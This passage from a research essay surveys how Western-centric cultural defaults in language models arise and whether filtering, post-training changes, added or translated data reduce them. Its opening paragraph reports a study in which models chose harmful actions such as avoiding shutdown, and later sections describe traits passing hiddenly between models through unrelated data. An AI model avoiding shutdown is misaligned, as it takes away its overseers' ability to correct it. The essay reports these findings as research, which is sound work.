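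But filtering can weaken a tendency if the text behind it is easy to identify. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed the 9.3% of their pretraining data that discussed AI systems, including science fiction about evil machines. They then tested the model on scenarios in which an AI assistant had to choose between a responsible action and a harmful one, such as avoiding shutdown. The filtered model chose the harmful action 31% of the time, compared with 45% for the unfiltered one. When they deleted nothing and instead added invented stories about well-behaved AI, equal to about 1% of the data, the figure fell to 9%.

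So filtering may work on some propensities. Stories about AI are easy to find by searching for words related to AI, but no similar list of words would find text written on the assumption that everybody has an oven.

### When the best suspects make no difference

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tested filtering on traits that are spread across many documents, such as a liberal lean, a habit of presenting both sides, and telling users that their feelings are valid. They used supervised fine-tuning data, not pretraining data, and trained a small add-on to the model on about 25,000 examples sampled from Olmo 3's public data.

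For each trait, the researchers used an AI judge, linear probes and several other methods to rank the training examples by how much they seemed to contribute to it. They then deleted the top 10% or 25% and retrained the model. For most traits, this reduced the trait no more than deleting the same number of examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with words such as "feeling" or "concern", yet deleting 10% of the data did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often. The main exception was refusing harmful requests, which filtering did reduce.

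The AI judge worked in a separate test, where the cause of the harmful answers was in one identifiable set of documents. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Such advice can make a model give harmful answers on other subjects too, and the model trained on the mixture gave harmful answers 18.7% of the time. The judge picked out 5,837 of the 6,000 risky examples, and deleting its selection reduced harmful answers to zero. Deleting half the data at random reduced them only to 13.9%.

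Training only on coding problems also produced the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned these traits as part of a general picture of how an assistant behaves, and that almost any examples of an assistant at work would bring them out. If so, the experiment is little evidence about filtering pretraining data, where the model may have learned the traits, but it suggests that a Western default could remain even if every Western example were removed from the fine-tuning data.

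Better methods of tracing behaviours to training data might help. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* describes a method for predicting, before training, which behaviours a set of preference comparisons would strengthen or weaken. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what the model learned, and the company could trace each behaviour to the data responsible. This is encouraging for behaviours learned from preference data, which is far smaller than a pretraining corpus.

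### The arithmetic of deletion

Even if a developer could identify Western text perfectly, reducing Western bias has a different goal from filtering out weapons biology. There, the developer wants the model to know as little about the subject as possible, so deleting too much is a tolerable mistake. But almost everyone wants a model to still know about the West and just assume a Western setting less often. How often it does so depends on the proportion of Western text in the training data, and deleting one source changes that very little.

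If W is the Western share of the corpus, s is the share of the corpus that the developer deletes, and w is the Western share of the deleted text, then

new Western share = (W − s × w) / (1 − s)

Take a corpus that is 80% Western and delete a source that makes up a tenth of it and is 95% Western:

(0.80 − 0.10 × 0.95) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.705 / 0.90 = 78.3%

Even if the source were entirely Western, the share would fall only to 77.8%. The table shows what is left of 100 units of text after larger deletions.

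| What the developer deletes | Western text left | Other text left | Western share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| One source (10 units, 95% Western) | 70.5 | 19.5 | 78.3% |
| Three such sources | 51.5 | 18.5 | 73.6% |
| Sources that are 95% Western, until the shares are equal | 16.7 | 16.7 | 50% |
| Only Western documents, until the shares are equal | 20 | 20 | 50% |

A developer who deletes only Western documents has to remove 60% of the corpus, or three quarters of the Western text, to reach equal shares of Western and non-Western text. Deleting whole sources instead raises the loss to two thirds of the corpus, including a sixth of the non-Western text that the model needs.

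Losing 60% of the text might not ruin the model. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* reports that training on a heavily filtered dataset up to ten times can give better results than training once on a dataset ten times larger. With 40% of the corpus left, two and a half passes would provide the original amount of training, and the repetition might help the model remember the details of, for example, a Ghanaian wedding. But the paper's result depends on filters meant to keep the best text, while this deletion would remove Western documents regardless of quality.

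However many times the model reads the remaining text, it contains no more facts about Ghana than before.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering may also miss traits in text written by another model. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which one model picks up a trait from another through data that never mentions the trait. Nature published a version of the study in 2026.

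*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by telling it to love cats, then have it respond to unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers. They train a "student" model on the responses and ask it to name its favourite animal. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a student trained only on the teacher's numbers sometimes gave answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

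The explanation that Cloud and colleagues offer assumes that the teacher and student began with the same weights. In simplified form, suppose that acquiring the trait changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ, and that the student learns to match the teacher's outputs by reducing the squared difference. One small training step then changes the student's weights by approximately

step = η JᵀJΔ

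where η is the size of the step and J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. Multiplying the step by Δ shows whether the two changes point the same way:

Δ · step = η‖JΔ‖²

The right-hand side is a square times a positive number, so it can't be negative. Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers therefore tends to move its weights towards the teacher's, possibly including the weights behind the teacher's preference for cats. If the student started from different weights, the same change could have quite different effects, and this argument would no longer apply.

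Later work found that sharing a starting point helps a lot but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small Pythia student models on numbers from teacher models that preferred a particular animal. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
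|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gain is the increase in the probability of naming the animal. Teacher-student pairs of the same model had no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from the numbers it wrote.

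The data did contain a trace of the trait, though a reader wouldn't notice it. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, keeping only how often each number appeared. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in a set of OLMo models. So a slight preference for some numbers over others can be enough to pass on a preference for an animal. A cultural default could plausibly pass between models in a similar way, through many small choices that look harmless individually.

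The effect is often fragile. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, found that it depends mainly on the 5% to 18% of tokens at which teachers with different traits would have produced different tokens. Rewording the prompts or mixing data from several teachers mostly stopped it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect comes from training a small add-on instead of the whole model. However, Tang and colleagues found it in a small model when they trained all the weights, and *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* reports the same result with suitable training settings.

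### What this means for text written by models

Developers such as the Olmo 3 team train models on large amounts of synthetic text. If the model that wrote the text has a Western default, deleting every document with an American setting might not remove all of that default's influence. The risk is greatest when the model that writes the training data and the model trained on it share the same base model.

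The evidence for subliminal learning doesn't show that cultural bias spreads this way. The original study tested simple traits, such as favourite animals and trees, and its authors say more complex traits need further research, according to Nature Asia. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* extended the work to a preference for a particular letter in multiple-choice tests. The effect appeared in seven of eight models, but the shift ranged from under 0.2 percentage points to about 10. A cultural default involves many more choices than a favourite letter or animal.

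The usual experiments also fine-tune an already trained model on only the teacher's output. A new base model starts with random weights and is trained on text from many sources, which should weaken the effect. In Tang and colleagues' experiments with numbers, models at early stages of pretraining picked up little from any teacher. Transfer between different models may be easier with ordinary prose, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* notes that it can occur when the requests cover many subjects.

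Most synthetic text could spread the bias through what it openly describes, without any hidden signal. If a model writes a million word problems about Jake, his quarters and his school's football team, the next model can learn from them to treat American life as the default. To test whether a hidden signal can also spread the bias, researchers could tell a teacher model to assume that it is in Indonesia, have it write only lists of numbers, train a student model on those lists, and then ask the student to describe a family dinner.

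## Does post-training create the bias or bring it back?

A base model trained on perfectly balanced text could still become more Western in post-training. Research on the cultural default suggests that supervised fine-tuning has a large effect on which countries a model names, while research on stereotypes and reasoning errors finds that pretraining matters more. Both can be right, because the first concerns a model's default answers and the second concerns its associations.

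### Asking a model to choose a place

*Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tests which cultures models default to, using a question set called CROQ (Culture-Related Open Questions). GPT-5.1 drafted 20 questions on each of 66 subjects, such as "What traditional dances exist?", and the researchers removed repetitions and any mention of a real place. Translating the 1,320 questions into 24 languages gave 31,680 in all. Each prompt included instructions to choose a place and answer briefly. Another model then listed up to five places that each answer mentioned or implied, and was right about 98% of the time in a manual check.

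The eight models tested date from 2024 and 2025 and include GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3.2. They mostly chose countries where the prompt's language is official. Command R referred to such countries 43 times per 100 questions, the lowest rate, and GPT-4o mini 78 times, the highest.

Among the other countries, Japan came first with 13,261 references, followed by the United States with 9,518. Five models named Japan more often than the United States, GPT-4o mini and Command R did the reverse, and Gemini named the two equally often. Even in English, the models named Japan 2,893 times and the United States 2,028 times. The order varied by subject. The United States came ahead of Japan on geography and the economy, and Japan came third or fourth on politics and history.

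Japan's lead may be consistent with a Western default, because being told to choose a place is unusual. CROQ measures which countries a model picks when it has to give an example of a culture, and these may differ from the ones it defaults to when the prompt doesn't raise the subject. A person who has to pick any country and describe its traditional dances might well pick Japan, because its traditions are famous and distinctive. The same person might set a story about a family dinner in their own country without thinking about it.

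The models also named a wider range of countries in languages with more web text (a rank correlation of 0.84 across the 24 languages). In Assamese, 83% of answers named countries where the language is official, compared with 31% in English. Deleting a lot of English text might therefore narrow the range of countries that models name in English, though this correlation can't establish that it would.

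### What changes after fine-tuning

To find out when these preferences appear, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared base models with their finished versions, in English only. They measured how evenly each model spread its choices with *normalised entropy*:

E = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_N ln p_N) / ln N

N is the number of different countries the model named, and p₁ is the share of references that went to the first of them. An entropy of 1 means the model named every country on its list equally often, and an entropy near 0 means it nearly always named the same one. If a model names four countries 25 times each, its entropy is 1. If it names the United States 85 times and each of the other three countries 5 times, its entropy is 0.59/1.39 = 0.42.

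The OLMo models are the most useful here because their developers also released versions that had supervised fine-tuning (SFT) but no later training. The last two columns give shares of the questions each model answered, which are rough because one answer can mention several countries.

| Model and stage | Normalised entropy | Countries named | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, base | 0.84 | 102 | 8% | 5% |
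| OLMo 2 7B, after SFT | 0.63 | 151 | 49% | 12% |
| OLMo 2 7B, finished | 0.64 | 158 | 45% | 13% |
| OLMo 2 32B, base | 0.77 | 88 | 19% | 5% |
| OLMo 2 32B, after SFT | 0.65 | 151 | 30% | 28% |
| OLMo 2 32B, finished | 0.71 | 161 | 29% | 17% |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.74 | 114 | 26% | 5% |
| Olmo 3 7B, after SFT | 0.66 | 145 | 17% | 32% |
| Olmo 3 7B, finished | 0.64 | 124 | 13% | 37% |

In all three models, the largest change came during SFT. Later training changed the two 7B models much less, but in the 32B model it reversed about half of both the fall in entropy and the rise in Japan's share. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues conclude that SFT is the main source of the bias.

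However, the entropy scores exaggerate the change. Entropy fell even though the models named more countries after fine-tuning, partly because the formula divides by ln N. Suppose a model that named four countries 25 times each now names them 24 times each and four new countries once each. Its choices are a little more varied, but its normalised entropy drops from 1 to 0.75.

Raising N to the power E avoids this problem. It gives the number of equally common countries that would produce the same spread. For OLMo 2 7B, this number falls from about 49 to 24 during SFT and ends at 26, so its choices became much more concentrated. For OLMo 2 32B, it falls from 31 to 26 and then rises to 37, so the finished model was slightly less concentrated than the base model. The two Gemma 2 models also became less concentrated by this measure. The smaller one's normalised entropy also rose, from 0.70 to 0.71,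 although the paper's text describes a fall in every model.

The researchers also gave the base models a different prompt, with four worked examples, two of which chose a country. If a model repeated one of those countries, they counted the question as unanswered. Across the eight pairs of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models, the base versions left an average of 243 of the 1,320 questions unanswered, compared with 13 for the finished versions. The United States' share of answered questions hardly changed, from about 28% in the base models to 26% in the finished ones, while Japan's rose from 14% to 26%. When three finished OLMo models received the base models' prompt, the United States and Japan still featured prominently, so the prompt's wording doesn't explain everything.

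SFT made OLMo 2 7B far more likely to choose the United States, but made Olmo 3 7B less likely to choose it and much more likely to choose Japan. The fine-tuning data presumably differed in some relevant way, but Fernandez de Landa and colleagues did not examine it.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) compared two sets of fine-tuning data, but they measured opinions on issues such as immigration and abortion, not cultural defaults. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on either WildChat (real conversations with GPT-3.5) or Alpaca (model-written answers to everyday tasks). GPT-4o then classified the models' answers to 550 questions as supporting a position, opposing it or staying neutral.

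On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, and the shift was nearly complete after 9% of the training. Training on Alpaca barely affected neutrality but raised support for immigration by 15 points. Both models seem to have copied their examples, since 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca answers were supportive. The people who compiled these datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold opinions. A model could pick up a cultural default in the same way, by training on answers from an older assistant that tended to set its examples in America.

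### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Other evidence points to pretraining. In Yahia and colleagues' experiments, stereotype scores rose early in pretraining and then stayed fairly level through post-training. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested more directly whether a bias comes from pretraining or from the fine-tuning data. They studied cognitive biases, systematic errors of reasoning such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. Their list of 32 biases includes stereotyping but no measure of the cultural default.

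They used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, and the instruction dataset that went with each, Tulu 2 and Flan. They trained each model on each dataset with three random seeds, which produced 12 models. To score a bias, they compared a model's answers to a neutral question with its answers to a loaded version. For example, they asked a model how much of a budget to allocate, and in the loaded version they first asked whether it intended to allocate more than 74%.

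Each model's 32 scores can be treated as a point in a space with 32 dimensions, so that models with similar biases lie close together. The *silhouette score* measures how well a way of grouping the points fits. For each model,

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance from the other models in its group and b is its average distance from the models in the other group. A score of 1 means tight, widely separated groups, and 0 means that a model is no closer to its own group than to the other.

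Grouping the models by pretrained model gave an average of 0.104. Grouping them by fine-tuning data gave 0.028, hardly better than the 0.014 for random groups. Models therefore had more similar biases when they shared a pretrained model than when they shared fine-tuning data. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

But 0.104 is a low score. Models with the same pretrained model were only about 11% closer together than those without. When the researchers used a separate score for each test scenario, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.066 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.034, which was also better than chance. OLMo and T5 differ in size and design, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of their pretraining text. To save computing, the researchers trained an add-on to each model instead of all its weights.

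The results are more revealing for *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds believable. On one measure of it, neither base model's score differed significantly from zero. After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the datasets, most of the OLMo models stayed negative and most of the T5 models stayed positive. So fine-tuning brought out a bias that the base models hadn't shown, but pretraining had largely determined its direction.

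If cultural defaults work like this, a base model could pass every test for Western-centric bias and still become biased after fine-tuning because of something it learned in pretraining. Testing only the base model would then make it seem that deleting data had worked when it hadn't.

### An association and a default are different quantities

The stereotype tests and CROQ also measure different things. The stereotype tests don't measure how strongly a model prefers one sentence to another, but that strength matters a great deal when a model has to choose a country.

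Suppose a base model writes scenes of family dinners and sets each one in one of five countries, with the probabilities in the first row below. Fine-tuning then shifts probability toward the most likely countries. For simplicity, assume it cubes each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| | United States | Japan | India | Jordan | Ghana | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
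| Base model | 30% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 0.96 |
| After fine-tuning | 49% | 28% | 15% | 6% | 2% | 0.77 |

The order of the countries hasn't changed, so a test that compared them two at a time would give the same result before and after post-training. But the United States has gone from under a third of the dinners to about half, and Ghana has almost disappeared. An association can therefore form early in pretraining and survive every later stage, while post-training greatly strengthens the default.

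Real fine-tuning doesn't follow such a neat rule, and it can also change the order of the countries a model favours. The base version of Olmo 3 7B named the United States about five times as often as Japan, while the finished version named Japan nearly three times as often as the United States. Post-training seems to have changed which country the model favoured most, not just strengthened an existing preference. However, the base model left 608 questions unanswered, so its original preferences are uncertain.

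### Does it matter who judges the answers?

Preference training relies on people's judgments of which answer is better, so their backgrounds could also influence a model. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) used 245 questions from international opinion surveys to measure how closely models agreed with people in different countries before and after post-training. The base version of Llama 2 agreed with Americans 0.3 percentage points more than with Jordanians, and post-training widened that gap to 4.5 points in the chat version. The base version was 2.5 points closer to Nigerians than to Americans, but the chat version was 3.5 points closer to Americans. Llama 2's agreement with Germans and Australians, relative to Americans, did not change significantly.

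These models are very old. Meta never released the version of Llama 2 that had been through SFT but not preference training, so the study can't separate the effects of the two stages for that model. It could separate them for models based on Mistral, using a word-guessing game that tests how well a model handles different kinds of English. In one of these models, SFT raised accuracy by 29 points on American conversations, 20 on Nigerian ones and 15 on Indian ones, while preference training had much smaller effects.

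The annotators' nationality can't directly explain the bias in three of the four finished assistants, because GPT-4 supplied the preference judgements used to train them.

Developers often use the judgements to train a *reward model*, which scores each answer as a proxy for the judges' approval. Ryan and colleagues found that one such model, Starling's, ranked countries much as Americans did in a 2017 Gallup poll (a correlation of 0.93), but the assistant trained with it did not acquire that ranking. The researchers suspect that the preference training included few questions about countries, so the reward model's ranking had little chance to affect the assistant.

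Reward models also inherit values from pretraining, because developers usually build them from existing language models. When scoring answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Llama gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom", while one built on Gemma favored "Love". Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that such differences persisted when they trained both kinds on the same preference data. About 100,000 comparisons largely removed the difference between Llama and Gemma, but not those between Qwen and either of them. The study concerns general values, not cultures, but it suggests that hiring judges from more countries wouldn't give a developer complete control over the reward model's preferences.

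The standard formula for preference training shows how a majority's taste can crowd out everyone else's:

p_final(answer) ∝ p_before(answer) × e^(β × reward)

β sets how strongly training pursues the reward. Suppose 60% of judges prefer frank advice about a family dispute and 40% prefer advice that keeps the peace. A typical reward model would score the frank answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If the model originally gave each answer half the time and β is 10, it will end up giving the frank answer about 98% of the time. *Hidden Consensus* (2026), which focuses on Malaysia, warns that a diverse group of annotators may not help for this reason, if developers reduce their disagreements to a single score.

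In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of model answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, then trained models on the ratings of different groups. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity scores by 3.5 percentage points, and training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness scores by 4.9 points. The raters' backgrounds affected the models, but not by much. The researchers did not compare models trained on American and German ratings, and both countries are Western anyway.

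Judges can also choose only among the answers they see. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers that reflected different values on the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. People's preferences varied widely within each country, but all 21 language models tested leaned towards secular and self-expression values in English, and their answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. Only 15% of typical four-answer sets from a model included an answer that reflected traditional values.

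Zhang and colleagues then had a model judge answers, always favouring a particular value such as tradition, and fine-tuned Llama models on its choices. With ordinary sets of answers, the fine-tuned models were hardly more traditional than the originals. When a single model wrote four answers "that represent diverse values" for the same judge to choose from, the fine-tuned models beat the originals on the chosen value about 70% to 90% of the time. If every answer tells an Indonesian user to set firm boundaries with their relatives, even an all-Indonesian panel can't teach the model to give different advice by choosing among them.

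Bhatia and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about opinions. In the preference data they examined, the better and worse answers usually took the same position and differed mainly in style. Training on this data changed the models' opinions less than SFT had, although one method raised support for climate action by as much as 27 points. When they wrote pairs of answers that took opposite sides and trained on those, another method raised one model's support for immigration by 53 points.

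Some researchers have tried to adapt models to particular countries. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) builds country-specific reward models, but uses only preferences expressed in English. *Population Fidelity* (2026) reports that fine-tuning for German culture made a model's answers more representative of people's views in 42.5% of comparisons and less representative in 49.7%. Fine-tuning for Mexican culture did no better. None of these experiments changed only the judges' nationality and then measured the model's cultural default, so the effect of the judges' nationality on that default remains unknown.

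### What cleaner pretraining data could achieve

Suppose a base model sets 80% of its family dinner scenes in the United States (odds of 4 to 1), and post-training triples those odds. The finished model will have odds of 12 to 1, or 92% American dinners. If the developer balances the pretraining data so that the base model starts at 50%, the same post-training will give odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. The finished model keeps some of the benefit of balancing but still sets most dinners in the United States.

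This calculation assumes that post-training multiplies the base model's odds by a fixed amount, as in the preference-training formula. SFT may preserve even less of the benefit, because it teaches the model to imitate specific answers. The base version of OLMo 2 7B named the United States in only about 8% of the questions it answered, a lower rate than many developers could hope to reach by deleting Western text. After SFT, it did so in about half. Post-training data also contains a smaller share of cultural text than pretraining data, so relatively few examples may be enough to set the default.

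Cleaner pretraining data could do more to reduce Western-centric associations, since those seem to form early and persist. It might also weaken hidden tendencies like the ones Itzhak and colleagues found, which appear only after fine-tuning. If the developer also built the reward model from the base model trained on this data, the reward model's preferences might become less Western.

Researchers could check this without pretraining anything by giving the same SFT to the public DataDecide models trained with and without Reddit, then asking them the CROQ questions. If the two gave similar answers after SFT but different answers before it, that would suggest the fine-tuning examples matter more than the deleted source. Changing those examples would also be much cheaper than rebuilding the base model.

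## Does adding or rebalancing data work better than deleting it?

Adding text about a culture can teach a model facts it lacks, which deletion can't do. Developers who trained models on a lot more Japanese text mostly got large gains in knowledge of Japan. Models built for India have done much worse, probably in part because so much of their added text was translated from English. No published experiment seems to have compared adding with deleting as ways to change which culture a model defaults to, so the evidence on that question is indirect.

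### Three ways to reach an even mix

Suppose a developer has 80 units of Western text and 20 units of non-Western text, can train on at most 100 units, and wants half of the training text to be non-Western.

| Method | Western text the model reads | Other text the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Delete Western text until the shares are equal, then repeat what is left | 20 units, 2.5 times each | 20 units, 2.5 times each |
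| Reweight the existing text | 50 of the 80 units, once each | 20 units, 2.5 times each |
| Add 30 units of new non-Western text | 50 of the 80 units, once each | 50 units, once each |

If a model's defaults follow the proportions in its training data, all three methods should change the default by about the same amount. Reweighting is still better than deletion because the model trains on 50 different units of Western text instead of repeating the same 20. Only the third method adds new information about Ghana.

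Developers have plenty of room to give other languages more weight, because their training data seems to be much more English than the web is. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated each model's language mix by having it generate 100,000 texts without a prompt and identifying their languages. English made up 73% of the texts from Qwen3, 75% from Gemma 3 and 92% from Llama 3.1, but only 43% of a sample from Common Crawl. Japanese made up 4.2% of the crawl sample and between 0.4% and 1.8% of the models' texts. A model's output is an imperfect guide to its training data, although languages ranked similarly in both for Llama 2, whose developers published the language shares. Language is also only a rough proxy for culture, since English text includes Indian newspapers and Spanish text includes writing from Spain.

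### What more Japanese text buys

Takase and Honda also tested models made by *continual pretraining*, which means pretraining an existing model further, in this case on Japanese. The last column averages three tests of knowledge about Japan, so these results concern the cultural knowledge gap and not the default.

| Model | Japanese tokens in original pretraining (estimated) | Japanese tokens added later | Average score |
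|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 274 billion | none | 43.3 |
| Swallow 8B, built on Llama | 274 billion | 210 billion | 69.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 144 billion | none | 53.7 |
| ELYZA 32B, built on Qwen | 144 billion | 20 billion | 61.7 |
| ABEJA 32B, built on Qwen | 144 billion | 70 billion | 68.0 |
| LLM-jp 13B, Japanese from the start | 911 billion | none | 67.1 |
| Sarashina 3B, Japanese from the start | 2,339 billion | none | 67.4 |

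Another model built on Qwen, Bakeneko, had 18 billion extra tokens of Japanese and did not improve.

Across these and some smaller models, the cultural scores rose with the logarithm of the computing spent on Japanese:

score = a + b × log₂(C)

where C is the number of parameters times the number of Japanese tokens. Every doubling of C adds b points, however large C already is. If b were 5 and a model started at 40, the costs would be:

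| Score | Computing spent on Japanese, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 40 | 1 |
| 45 | 2 |
| 50 | 4 |
| 60 | 16 |
| 80 | 256 |

The first ten points take 3 times the original computing, while the last twenty take 240 times as much. A developer could therefore close part of a knowledge gap with relatively little computing, but would probably never have enough to close all of it this way.

The same curve makes rebalancing attractive for languages with very little text. Suppose a training mix has 1,000 billion tokens of English and one billion of Hausa, and the curve applies to both. Replacing one billion tokens of English with new Hausa text would raise the Hausa score by 5 points and lower the English score by less than a hundredth of a point. Deleting half the English would lower the English score by 5 points and leave the Hausa score unchanged.

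This calculation depends heavily on a loosely fitting trend, which accounts for 57% of the variation between models, and Takase and Honda studied only Japanese. They conclude that continual pretraining has no cost advantage over training from scratch, because both follow the same curve. But Swallow scored higher than LLM-jp with about a third as much computing on Japanese, so starting from a strong general model may help more than the curve suggests. Swallow's developers may also have chosen text that suited the tests.

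### When there is no more text

Many languages don't have another billion tokens to add. *Enemray* (2026), a project for Hassaniya, the Arabic of Mauritania, has a clean corpus of 11,629 documents and about 20.9 million tokens. The corpus would have to be more than 32,000 times as large to match LLM-jp's Japanese text. *BYOL* (2026) describes training mixes of 433 million tokens for Chichewa and 745 million for Māori, but only a third of each was originally written in that language. Another third is English, and the rest is a translation of that English text.

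Translation can supply almost unlimited text, and models trained on it do well on some tests. In *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) translated about 100 billion tokens of educational English web pages into nine languages and trained a small model on the result. The model averaged 44.4% on Swahili tests of comprehension and reasoning, compared with 40.2% for a Gemma model twice its size. None of the tests was designed to measure cultural knowledge.

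*MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) compared models of the same design trained on either English text translated into the target languages or web text originally written in those languages. On standard tests in five European languages, the model trained on translations needed 28 billion tokens to match the scores the other reached with 100 billion.

In Norwegian, the result depended on the test. Models trained on original Norwegian text did better throughout training at completing idioms and answering quiz questions from Norway's public broadcaster. Late in training, the models trained on translations did better on Norwegian versions of two American tests of common sense and science. Many multilingual tests are translations from English, so familiarity with English-language material may raise scores on them. Norway is also a Western country, and the loss from training on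 translations would presumably be greater for Ghana.

Idahl and colleagues trained each model only once, and their English source was filtered more strictly for quality than the original-language text, so they can't say how much translation itself contributed. *WAON* (2025) made a more even comparison, though with models that match images to captions. It used ten million captions originally written in Japanese and ten million translated ones, all filtered the same way. The original captions mentioned each Japanese concept 5 to 12 times as often, and the models trained on them did better on tests of Japanese culture.

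*Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) points out that a translated corpus keeps the content of its source documents, so translating a million descriptions of American family dinners into Hindi adds no descriptions of Indian ones. It could strengthen the model's Western default for Hindi speakers, because the model would learn that dinners described in Hindi are often American, though none of these studies tested this.

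Translated text may be more useful for teaching a model a language than for teaching it about the language's speakers. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) supports the first use. Models trained on machine-translated Indonesian or Tamil, and then briefly on original text, predicted original text better than models trained only on the same amount of original text. A developer with little local text may therefore benefit from training on translations first and saving the local text for the end. Text added late in training can have a large effect, as the experiment with 6,400 Chinese government-scripted articles showed.

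### Models built for India

Some researchers, including Kan and colleagues, recommend developing models aligned with local values. But building a model in or for a region isn't enough, since neither Qwen nor AceGPT was close to its intended population on the cultural map. In the most thorough test, *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six models built for Indian users with six general ones, including GPT-4o, on values, customs and writing.

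On the cultural map, the average American was closer to India than any of the six Indian models was when the prompt didn't mention India. Agarwal and colleagues also used 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans differ, and calculated

lean = [similarity(model, India) − similarity(model, US)] / [1 − similarity(India, US)]

Similarity compares two sets of answer percentages and is 1 if they are identical. A lean of 1 means the model's answers match India's, and −1 means they match the United States'. If a model's similarity is 0.5 to India and 0.6 to the United States, and the two countries' similarity to each other is 0.5, the lean is (0.5 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.5) = −0.2. Sarvam-M, the best of the Indian models overall, scored about −0.22, further towards the United States than Mistral's general model, on which it was built. No model leaned significantly towards India.

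A lean towards the United States isn't always a fault. When asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country, 53% of respondents in India said it would be very or somewhat good, compared with 17% in the United States. Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98%. That matches neither population, but many developers wouldn't want their model to endorse military rule because half of a country's respondents did.

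Questions about customs don't have this problem because they have correct answers. The table shows how accuracy on a multiple-choice test differed between four Indian models and the general models they came from.

| General model → Indian model | Questions about India | Questions about the US |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
| Llama 2 → Airavata | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
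| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |

Only Aryabhatta improved on India by this measure, and the gain was small. The test had 46 questions about India, so a change of two points is about one question. In a separate test of Indian etiquette, Sarvam-M scored 35% and the Mistral model 61%, a difference of seven or eight questions out of 29. For example, Sarvam-M labeled it acceptable to pass the salt with the left hand, which many Indians consider rude.

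These comparisons may exaggerate the harm done by the Indian training. Developers of the Indian models often started from base models, but Agarwal and colleagues compared the resulting models with finished assistants from companies such as Google and Meta. Some of the Indian models may have scored lower because their developers were less practised at post-training.

The writing experiment comes closest to measuring the cultural default. 115 Indians wrote short essays about their favourite food, festival and public figure, and an email to their boss. Some had autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M. 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions for foods and public figures were not Indian, such as pizza and Oprah Winfrey. For festivals, it usually suggested Diwali, while GPT-4o suggested Christmas. But when one participant chose India's Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested celebrating with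 a barbecue.

Agarwal and colleagues blame the data. Most developers had fine-tuned Western models on instructions translated from English, or on very small amounts of Indian text. That would explain the contrast with Swallow, which was trained on 210 billion extra tokens of Japanese. But Krutrim, which an Indian company seems to have pretrained from scratch, also leaned towards American opinions, so this isn't the whole explanation. The Japanese tests also covered knowledge, which may be easier to add than values or etiquette.

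### More languages don't guarantee a better match

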